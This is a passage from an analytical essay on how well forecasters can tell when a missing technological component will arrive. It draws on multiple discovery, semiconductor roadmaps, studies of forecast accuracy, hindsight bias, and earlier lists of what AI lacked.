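Counting laboratories can therefore overstate the number of routes. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) gives an example. A prize is in one of 16 boxes, and each of eight searchers has a clue that is right 20 per cent of the time. If they all follow their own clues, somebody finds the prize 83 per cent of the time. If they pool the clues and all open the most likely box, they succeed only 38 per cent of the time, even though that box is nearly twice as likely to be right as any single clue. Eight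 people with no clues who opened eight different boxes would succeed half the time.

Unlike the searchers, real laboratories can change course after a failure, so the loss in a research field is probably smaller. But most fibre groups after 1966 did choose the same material, compound glasses, and a different material succeeded.

An observer can find a shared assumption by asking what single result would stop several projects at once. ITER and SPARC both need tokamaks to keep confining heat as earlier machines suggest they will, whereas laser fusion does not depend on this. Expert opinions can also be correlated. Farmer and Lafond list common information, herding and vested interests among the reasons, and note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

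### Simultaneous discovery

If separate teams often make the same discovery at about the same time, it may be that somebody is bound to make a discovery once the necessary parts exist. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the best-known early list of such cases, 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion as that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance. Ogburn and Thomas therefore did not offer their list as a means of prediction.

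In 1961, the sociologist of science Robert Merton collected about 260 cases of multiple discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One of his arguments was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after Cavendish died, and other people made them again.

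Merton also called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). It is hard to refute because publishing a discovery normally stops everyone else from making it. When a critic points to a discovery that only one person made, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that someone else would have made it too.

A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit each protein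 structure in a shared database before publication, so there is a record of rival teams' work. Two or more teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases.

The figure for patents is much lower. American patents once went to whoever made an invention first, and the patent office held a formal contest when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy counts 1,329 decisions in such contests against about 6.3 million patents, or 0.02 per cent. This is probably too low, because an inventor who finds an earlier patent has little reason to apply. INSEAD Knowledge also points out that journals can share credit between two teams, but the patent system cannot.

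Important inventions, by contrast, often attract more than one effort. Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. He found more than one effort based on an idea that could plausibly have worked for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes the stronger claim that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from accidents.

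Potter's figures are the better evidence because he started from a list that had not been compiled to illustrate multiple invention. But he had to judge whether efforts were independent, which was sometimes difficult. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after studying one of Charles Goodyear's samples.

The gap between 3 and 38 per cent probably reflects how many people were looking. Clancy notes that the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If one person drops a discovery and rivals have a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making it each year, there is a better than even chance that nobody will make it within 20 years. At 10 per cent a year, which he suggests for important ideas, the chance that nobody makes it in that time falls to 12 per cent. Even then, it takes nearly seven years for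 the chance of success to pass 50 per cent, so a discovery that is ready to be made may still be years away.

Two recent large-scale attempts to measure multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, show how much the result depends on the definition. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) selected 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite in place of earlier work, and counted papers as multiples if they displaced the same earlier paper. Most earlier papers had few such successors, and a few had many. This distribution is more uneven than the Poisson distribution they attribute to Merton, in which chance alone decides how many people make each discovery. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding and institutions affect how and when they happen. This uneven pattern would also be expected if researchers crowd onto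 a few questions.

Their measure does not establish that discoveries were independent. They count the DNA papers of Watson and Crick and of Franklin and Gosling as separate proposals of the double helix, although Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's group before he and Crick built their model. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) tested another method on 80 papers and confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, which left 34 independent cases.

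Simultaneous discovery appears to be rarer in AI research than in physics. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, finds it about ten times less common. The study suggests that AI researchers post their results online so quickly that a rival reads and cites the first paper instead of publishing the same discovery. If so, a low count of simultaneous discoveries does not mean that few people were close to the idea.

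Better evidence on ripeness comes from researchers who could not read each other's work. Clancy describes a problem that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis could not solve for 20 years, though Soviet mathematicians had already done a good deal of work on it. A research community can miss an answer it is able to find for decades if few of its members try the right approach.

This research supports a limited kind of ripeness. Once people recognise that a problem is important and the necessary parts exist, several teams are likely to get close, and the loss of any one inventor matters less. Ripeness is a weak basis for a forecast because the evidence for it is clearest after two teams have succeeded. Before then, an observer can count only attempts, which are a better measure of how much people want the component than of how near it is. For example, Potter reports more than 30 attempts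 to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831.

### Possible or soon?

An existence proof and ample room below the physical limit are signs that a component is possible, but both can be present for centuries without anyone coming closer to building it. Birds, for example, were evidence that flight was possible long before people could fly. Several funded approaches and a shrinking gap between current and required performance are signs that the component may come soon, but only if people continue the work.

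Crawford (2022) describes invention as a random process that starts only once the technology is possible and somebody will pay for it. He compares it to a gas, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but temperature and pressure determine the average behaviour. Research effort acts like temperature, and market size acts like pressure in one direction.

The comparison is loose, as he admits, but it matters for forecasting. If the signs show only that a component is possible, a forecaster has no basis for a date and should give a yearly probability, which will depend mostly on how many people are trying. A date makes sense only when there is also a trend on a scale that matters.

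| Question | Signs that help to answer it | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | None of the five | The observer needs an answer before looking for any of them |
| How good must it be? | None directly | The performance gap uses a threshold that comes from the design |
| Does nature permit it? | Existence proof, room below the physical limit | Yes, no, or not by the mechanism studied so far |
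| When will it arrive? | Gap and trend together, independent routes | A range of dates, or a chance of success by a given date |
| Is anything else missing? | Existence proof, if it covers the whole technology | That the parts can work together, at least under the conditions of the proof |

Showing that one component is possible, as Kao did with a block of silica, leaves the last question open. Trials with a crude substitute for the missing component, such as the glider flights, come closer to answering it.

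## How well would those signs have worked in the past?

Testing the signs on past cases requires a fixed rule for turning them into a forecast. One possible rule is to predict that a component will pass its threshold within ten years if nature seems to permit it and at least one of three further conditions holds: the trend would close the gap in that time, people are pursuing two or more independent routes, or a laboratory sample of the right material already meets the threshold. A predicted component that arrives within ten years is a hit, and one that does not is a false alarm. An unpredicted component that arrives in that time is a miss.

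| Date and component | Does nature seem to permit it? | Signs that it is near | Predicted? | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901: a way to balance and steer an aeroplane | Yes, birds do it | Several routes: shifting the pilot's weight, sprung wings, twisting the wings | Yes | Wrights' flight, 1903 | Hit |
| July 1966: fibre losing under 20 dB/km | Probably | None | No | Corning, 1970 | Miss |
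| April 1969: the same fibre | Yes | A block of silica at about 5 dB/km | Yes | Corning, 1970 | Hit |
| 1985: superconductor above 77 K | Most theorists doubted it | None: the record had not moved since 1973 | No | 93 K in 1987 | Miss |
| 1995: magnetically confined plasma that heats itself | Yes | A trend that would close the gap by about 2001 | Yes | Not yet | False alarm |
| 2015: qubits below the error threshold | Yes, by theorem | The best operations already good enough, and improving | Yes | Google, 2024 | Hit |

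The rule gives three hits, one false alarm and two misses. That is a respectable result, but it is sensitive to the ten-year limit. With a five-year limit, quantum error correction becomes a second false alarm. In 2014 John Martinis's group in Santa Barbara reported two-qubit operations that failed about 0.6 per cent of the time, when the surface code could tolerate roughly 1 per cent. An observer who judged the gap by that figure would have expected success almost at once, but it took ten years because other parts of the correction cycle also introduced errors.

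The fusion forecast fails because the trend had depended on governments building a larger machine every few years, and they stopped. The signs could not show this. The record triple product had grown at a log rate of about 0.36 a year for 38 years, so if the trend had continued, a fourfold gap would have closed in under four years and a tenfold gap in a little over six.

Both misses involve a component with no improving trend. In 1966 the clarity of glass was not improving because nobody had needed clearer glass, so the flat record was no evidence of how hard improvement would be. Superconductors are a harder case because physicists had searched steadily for decades, though mostly among metals. An observer who finds no trend should therefore ask how many people have been trying to improve the component, and with what materials, before treating it as distant.

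The 1901 success is less impressive than it looks, because an observer could have been right about the date without knowing what flight needed. One who thought the engine was the missing component would also have predicted flight within ten years, as would one who shared Chanute's faith in sprung wings.

The table also contains no correct negative, meaning a component that the signs placed far off and that did stay far off. Such cases are easy to find. The armourers of 1588 had no trend, no sample and no second route to a light bulletproof suit, so the rule would correctly have placed one far off. It would also have been right about fusion in 1957, when the gap was about 3 million and there was hardly a record to extrapolate. The rule's poor record on negative predictions is therefore partly due to the choice of cases. Six cases also prove little about its positive predictions. Three of the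 four came true, which is statistically compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

### Roadmaps for computer chips

Chipmakers made the most organised attempt to list missing components and when they would be needed. American companies began a shared plan in the early 1990s, and at the end of the decade companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined them to write the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Each edition set out what every manufacturing step would have to achieve, year by year, for about the next 15 years. The engineers left a requirement white if a manufacturable solution existed, coloured it yellow if they knew of one that was not yet ready, and coloured it red if they knew of none. They called a column full of red cells the "red brick wall".

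Each red cell in the roadmap listed a missing component and how good it had to be. The year beside it was when the industry would need the component to keep improving chips at the usual pace, so it was not quite a forecast. The roadmap also influenced what it described, because suppliers invested in the components marked in red.

Lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light, shows how such a plan can go wrong. The finest repeating lines that a single exposure can print have a width of

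*k*₁*λ*/NA,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor *k*₁ cannot fall below 0.25. With light of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) and an aperture of 0.93, the limit is 52 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nm, brings it down to about 10 nm even with an aperture of only 0.33. Anyone could therefore work out long in advance that 193 nm light would run out.

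Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT printed patterns with light of this kind in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a company to develop EUV with three American national laboratories, and its backers expected production around the mid-2000s. Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production with it in 2018 and 2019, well over ten years late.

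The light source caused much of the delay. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors that each reflect about 70 per cent of the light. After 11 reflections about 2 per cent is left. In the early 2000s the makers of lithography machines wanted a source of about 115 watts, assuming that the light-sensitive coating on the chip would need a dose of 5 millijoules per square centimetre. But an EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons, and random variation in their number made the printed edges ragged. The coatings turned out to need something nearer 20 millijoules, and the requirement rose to 250 watts. The original threshold was too low because it depended on a guess about a different component, the coating. The sources in the first machines that the Dutch company ASML shipped, around 2011,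 gave roughly 10 watts, and ASML reached 250 in 2017.

Chipmakers meanwhile printed finer lines by putting water between the lens and the chip, which raised the aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit to 36 nm, and later by using several exposures for a single layer. Burn Lin of TSMC was pressing for the water method in 2002, and it was in production about five years later. Another candidate on the roadmap, 157 nm light, never reached production. Intel dropped it in 2003 after long trouble with the lenses. The roadmap had correctly named the function that was needed, but it was much less reliable about which technology would provide it.

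The roadmap was also wrong about other obstacles. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz in 2010. Speeds levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz from about 2004, because faster chips would have produced more heat than a computer could remove. The roadmap described heat as a difficulty, but its projections assumed that somebody would solve it.

### How accurate have technology forecasts been?

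The best-known check covers 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if the average rating was "okay" or better. About 45 per cent passed. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation was rated poorly. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field.

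Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. That could be read more weakly, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first 100 were more than 83 per cent likely. The argument is good, but it does not show that the forecasts were bad, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

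*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with the outcomes and likewise found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to technical expertise, and specialists did no better in their own field. This suggests that comparing credentials is a poor way to settle a dispute such as the one between Langley and the Wrights.

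Neither study tested dates closely. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did so in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the stated year. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the method and the horizon length made a significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

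Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, then funded a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy and other subjects, and could verify 435. Under the same 30 per cent rule, 37 per cent of the technology forecasts succeeded. Across all 435 forecasts, the success rate varied little with the horizon, from 33 to 36 per cent. But the rule allows a 30-year forecast a window of 18 years and a ten-year forecast only six, so similar success rates do not mean that the longer forecasts were as precise as the shorter ones.

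Forecasts made by extrapolating a measured trend succeeded in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for forecasts made by asking experts. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by RAND, an American research organisation, so it is unclear whether the method or that particular panel was at fault. Some of the study's predictions were also odd. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

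Military forecasts appear to do much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology would exist by then, with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, again found an accuracy of 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition.

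Their test was easier to pass. A technology counted if any country had it in 2020 or earlier, so predicting a technology too late did not count as a failure. For example, one of the 81 statements is that a tank munition will be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire a laser-guided missile through the gun barrel in the 1980s. When a source said that a technology was possible if research went well, they recorded an unconditional prediction that it would be available. This worked against the forecasters, and it means that the scored statements differ slightly from the ones people made.

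| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | Judged a good prediction that had materialised | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, over ten years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, ten years or more ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
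| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | Available anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

The last column mostly measures how strict the scoring was. A more consistent finding is that forecasts about computing did better than others in three separate studies. Albright suggests that the trends in computing power and cost were apparent in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. That supports using a trend as a sign, though people may simply have made easier forecasts about computers.

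Extending current trends also worked well in newer work. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. They overestimated progress on some components and underestimated it on others. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had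 given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

But extending a trend is not a safe method by itself. Ray Kurzweil relies heavily on exponential trends, and the programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, puts his accuracy at 7 per cent. Kurzweil himself rated 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. The two sets of predictions are not identical, but a difference that large must also reflect who did the grading.

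### How long do inventions wait once they are possible?

All these studies start from forecasts, whereas Brian Potter's 2026 study starts from 166 inventions. To estimate how much earlier each could have appeared, Potter had Claude, Anthropic's language model, estimate its earliest feasible date, and compared that with the actual date. He published the full prompt and the output for every invention, so readers can check the reasoning.

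Most of the inventions could not have come much earlier. Marginal Revolution calls this reassuring because it suggests that people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible. The most overdue exceptions include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Nitrous oxide was already available in 1800, when the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that it might be useful in surgery, but hardly anyone acted on the idea, and surgeons did not adopt anaesthetics until the 1840s.

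A weakness of these estimates is that the language model was trained on the histories, so its dates will tend to follow whatever component historians credit. The late-1880s date for powered flight, for example, is based on the engine and leaves out control.

The larger problem is that every invention on the list was eventually made. The list cannot include a fusion power station, or anything that people wanted, worked on and gave up. The study can therefore estimate how soon an invention follows once all its components exist, but not how likely the last component is to arrive at all, which is what a forecaster needs to know. The short waits do help in judging whether the existing components are sufficient. If inventions usually follow quickly once they are possible, a long wait despite strong demand and repeated attempts suggests that something is still missing.

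### Hindsight bias and the choice of cases

People who look back also overestimate how much an observer could have known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. He gave students a short account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell some students how it ended. He told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so most of those students received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

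Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. The effect also appeared with false outcomes, so it did not come from better knowledge of history. Students also gave more weight to the facts that fitted the ending they had been told. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as other students who did not know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

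Histories of invention can lead to the same error. Maurer's 1956 measurements of scattering in glass look decisive now because clear fibre exists and histories of it cite them. In 1966 the measurements were one paper among many, and a reviewer could still overlook them in 1970. Anyone who scores the 1966 case today will probably rate "does nature permit it?" a little too generously. The opposite may happen with superconductors, where the theoretical limit now looks weak.

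The choice of examples adds a separate bias. Writers often cite Kao because his forecast came true and won him a Nobel Prize. William Little's 1964 proposal for an organic superconductor also rested on a calculation, but few people outside physics have heard of it because it came to nothing. Cases of delay are also selected. Crawford and others on The Roots of Progress ask why people waited so long for the bicycle, the cotton gin or the wheel, and they choose these inventions because the inventions look late. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list forecasts that look prescient, while those who don't list famous failures.

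### What an unbiased test would need

An unbiased test would begin with a set of named components chosen before the outcomes were known. The red cells in one edition of the chip roadmap would be a good set because each has a threshold and a year, and they include components that never came. Scorers would apply the signs using only documents from before the chosen date. They should also not know what happened next, since Fischhoff's results suggest that asking them to ignore it would not be enough. Finding such scorers is feasible for an obscure etching process but hardly for the aeroplane. A language model could also do the scoring if it were trained only on text written before the chosen date.

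The forecasts would have to be probabilities. If a forecaster gives a component a 70 per cent chance, the squared error is 0.09 if it arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is called the Brier score, and forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The signs would also have to be compared with a simpler method, such as extrapolating trends or using the share of components that usually arrive in ten years. Open Philanthropy found that past exercises rarely allow such a comparison, and was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used as a baseline. About 100 components would be enough to estimate a success rate to within roughly 10 percentage points.

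Even such a test would catch only false alarms among components that people had named. To count the misses, somebody would have to list the important components that arrived in a given decade and search earlier documents for anyone who had asked for them. Kott and Perconti call the lack of such a count a profound limitation of their own study and of most others in the field. They add that, for an army, failing to foresee a technology is as serious as expecting one that never comes.

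The alternative is to make forecasts now and wait to see whether they come true. Open Philanthropy intends to keep recording numerical long-range forecasts about its own work, and each will take at least ten years to score.

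## How have earlier lists of what AI lacks fared?

AI researchers and their critics have been naming what machines lack since the 1960s, often in print and with reasons. Each list is in effect a prediction that existing methods will not supply the missing abilities, and sometimes that a particular new component will. Most of the predictions below are at least six years old, so they can be checked against the AI of late 2026.

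### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. In the perceptrons that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, only one layer of weights could learn. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such machines could not do some tasks that seem easy.

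In the smallest example, a unit has two inputs with weights *a* and *b*, and it fires when the total weight of the inputs that are on exceeds *c*. It should fire only when exactly one input is on. It must stay off when neither is on, so *c* is at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is on, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *c*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*c*, which is at least *c*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on, whatever the weights.

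One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, if it fires only when both inputs are on and has a large negative weight. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. Their proof was sound, but they guessed wrongly that extending the work to more layers would prove "sterile". They did think the guess was worth checking.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the extra layers. It uses units whose output changes smoothly, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the result. The method works back through the layers from the error at the output, calculates how each weight affects that error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland had published the underlying calculation in 1970, a year after *Perceptrons*.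 As with the heat-stable enzyme for PCR, the component existed for years before the people who needed it started using it.

Other components were still missing. Networks with a few layers learned to read handwritten digits, but deeper ones barely learned at all. With the units then in use, each layer typically cut the error signal to a quarter or less, so about a millionth of it or less remained after ten layers. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on roughly a million labelled photographs. It nearly halved the best previous error rate on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in pictures.

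In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) dates the practical arrival of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to that year, and partly credits more data and computing power. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) also credit hardware and massive data sets, and add that the learning algorithms were often the same as in the 1980s. Hinton later said that in the 1980s labelled data sets were thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. He also blamed badly chosen starting weights and the wrong type of unit, so data and computing power were not all that was missing.

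A few people had argued beforehand that AI lacked computing power or data. Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, argued in 1976 that a lack of computing power was distorting the whole field's work. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft found that simple programs for a language task kept improving as their training text grew to a billion words, and suggested that collecting text might help more than refining algorithms. Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet a few years later because she thought the field was neglecting data. None of them could say how much computing power or data a neural network would need. Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2006 that deep networks needed a preliminary stage of training, one layer at a time, but the 2012 network he helped build did without it.

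### Moravec's computing threshold

Moravec, by then a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain in an article he wrote in 1997. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did similar work. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions per point. Matching the retina's roughly 0.02 grams of tissue therefore takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which he rounded to 100,000, so he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

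The best personal computers of the time managed roughly a billion operations a second, which left a gap of about 100,000 times, or nearly 17 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, closing it would take about 25 years, and Moravec expected cheap machines to do so in the 2020s. The forecast was good. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second in 2005, and in January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for home computers that could do the same for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1997 money.

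The card does not think like a person, so reaching the threshold was not sufficient. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but the large networks that followed also needed a great deal of computing to train. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a machine of Moravec's size about a century. It is also not known whether 10¹⁴ is the right figure for running a mind, since it assumes that all brain tissue computes about as intensively as the retina.

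### Learning from little experience

Lake and colleagues listed ingredients that machines would need in order to learn and think like people: an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds, causal models of the world, the ability to build new ideas out of old parts, and experience in how to learn. They set no thresholds for these ingredients, but performance on the two accompanying challenges could be measured.

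One example was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A DeepMind network played for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional managed after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, but they also needed long training. After two hours, one of them scored below 3.5 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for random play, so with equal experience the professional scored about 30 times as much.

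In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 of the standard Atari games, though it needed decades' worth of play on some of them. The next year EfficientZero scored above the human level on the median game after two hours of play per game. It did this partly by learning a model of each game and using it to plan, which is close to what Lake and colleagues had recommended. On Frostbite, it still scored less than a tenth of the professional's total.

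The other challenge was to learn a handwritten character from a single example, well enough to recognise it, draw new versions, break it into strokes and invent similar characters. A program that represents characters as sequences of strokes had already matched people at recognition in 2015. In a 2019 progress report, Lake and two collaborators found that neural networks had improved greatly at recognition but much less at the other tasks.

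A reviewer objected that comparing people with a neural network on Frostbite was unfair, because people bring years of experience to the game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines would therefore have to bring prior knowledge to new tasks. Language models get theirs from enormous amounts of text, and can then pick up many new tasks from a description or a few examples in the context. Marcus argued that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition, as people do when told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21. Current chatbots can do this easily.

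Language models still learn far less efficiently than children do, though critics have exaggerated the gap. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), John Etchemendy, interviewing the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, said GPT-3 had read 57 billion times as much as a person takes in over a lifetime, and concluded that something was wrong with the approach. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word pieces, a few hundred times Etchemendy's own figure of a billion words for a lifetime, so he had overstated the gap by a factor of more than 100 million.

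### Common sense and language

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. Several concerned language and everyday reasoning, and he illustrated them with questions from his work with Ernest Davis, such as whether a polyester shirt could be used in a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that AI needed "entirely different sorts of tools" in addition to deep learning.

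Chatbots now answer questions like these routinely. The main change was the transformer, a new kind of network that Google researchers published in June 2017, half a year before Marcus's paper. Companies then trained ever larger transformers on ever more text, and afterwards on people's ratings of their answers. Marcus had allowed that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". He did not estimate how much finite data could achieve, and nobody else had a reliable way to estimate it.

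In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that AI still needed breakthroughs in language and common sense, learning that builds on earlier learning, discovering useful high-level actions, and managing its own thinking. He didn't predict when they would arrive, and cited Szilard's chain reaction as a reason to distrust such predictions.

In an article for *MIT Technology Review* in early 2020, Etzioni proposed four "canaries", observable signs that would warn of human-level AI as a collapsing canary warned miners of gas. One was an AI that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his bag because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. Such sentences, called Winograd schemas, test whether a machine can tell what "it" refers to.

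*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's reply, reprints the article in full. A reader commented on the reply that a language model had already raised the best score on Winograd schemas from 63 to 71 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for people. GPT-3 reached nearly 90 per cent within months. In October 2020 Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He said that a proper Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person, should begin with the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including essays. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1,410 out of 1,600 on the SAT's reading and mathematics sections. Its essays for a different exam were about average. By then millions of people were discussing rich topics with ChatGPT.

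### Doing a whole job

Etzioni's other canaries were human-level self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that formulate their own learning problems. All three have partly fallen.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and has since extended it to other American cities. Its own researchers report fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on similar roads. The cars meet a standard of safety, but they keep to areas the company has mapped, whereas a human can drive in an unfamiliar town. Staff also advise the cars remotely when they get stuck.

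Medicine is further behind. In a 2025 study by Google researchers, actors playing patients exchanged typed messages with either a language model or a family doctor, and specialists rated the model higher on most measures. Etzioni set the bar at a doctor's abilities across a wide range of tasks and unexpected circumstances, and no system examines patients, follows them for years and takes responsibility for them.

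Etzioni thought the third of these the most interesting. He compared machine learning to baby penguins eating fish their parents have chewed, because people choose the problem, label the data and define success, leaving only the last stage to the machine. Language models can now do each of those steps on request, and AI companies use them in their own research, but people still decide what is worth learning. Whether this milestone has been reached therefore depends on whether it requires a machine to decide what is worth learning or only to design a training run.

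Etzioni also claimed that there would be "ample time" to prepare after a canary collapsed. The critic replied that preparation may take many years, and that the claim contradicts the purpose of the canaries, which are supposed to show that human-level AI is close. The conversational canary collapsed nearly four years ago. Some researchers, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023, have since argued that human-level AI has already arrived, but there is no general agreement that it has. This lack of agreement gives Etzioni some support, but it is little evidence of how much time is left.

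### The scores

The table lists the main items and the strongest claim that can fairly be made for each. Hindsight bias will make some early doubts look more foolish than they were.

| Missing item | Named by | Measurable threshold? | Met by late 2026? | What met it, or came closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to train several layers | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | No | Yes, 1986 | New method, in print since 1970 |
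| Computing power equal to a brain's | Moravec, 1997 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second | Yes, cheaply by 2025 | Steady trend in chips |
| Frostbite from two hours' play | Lake and colleagues | A professional's score | Either way | Learned models of the game |
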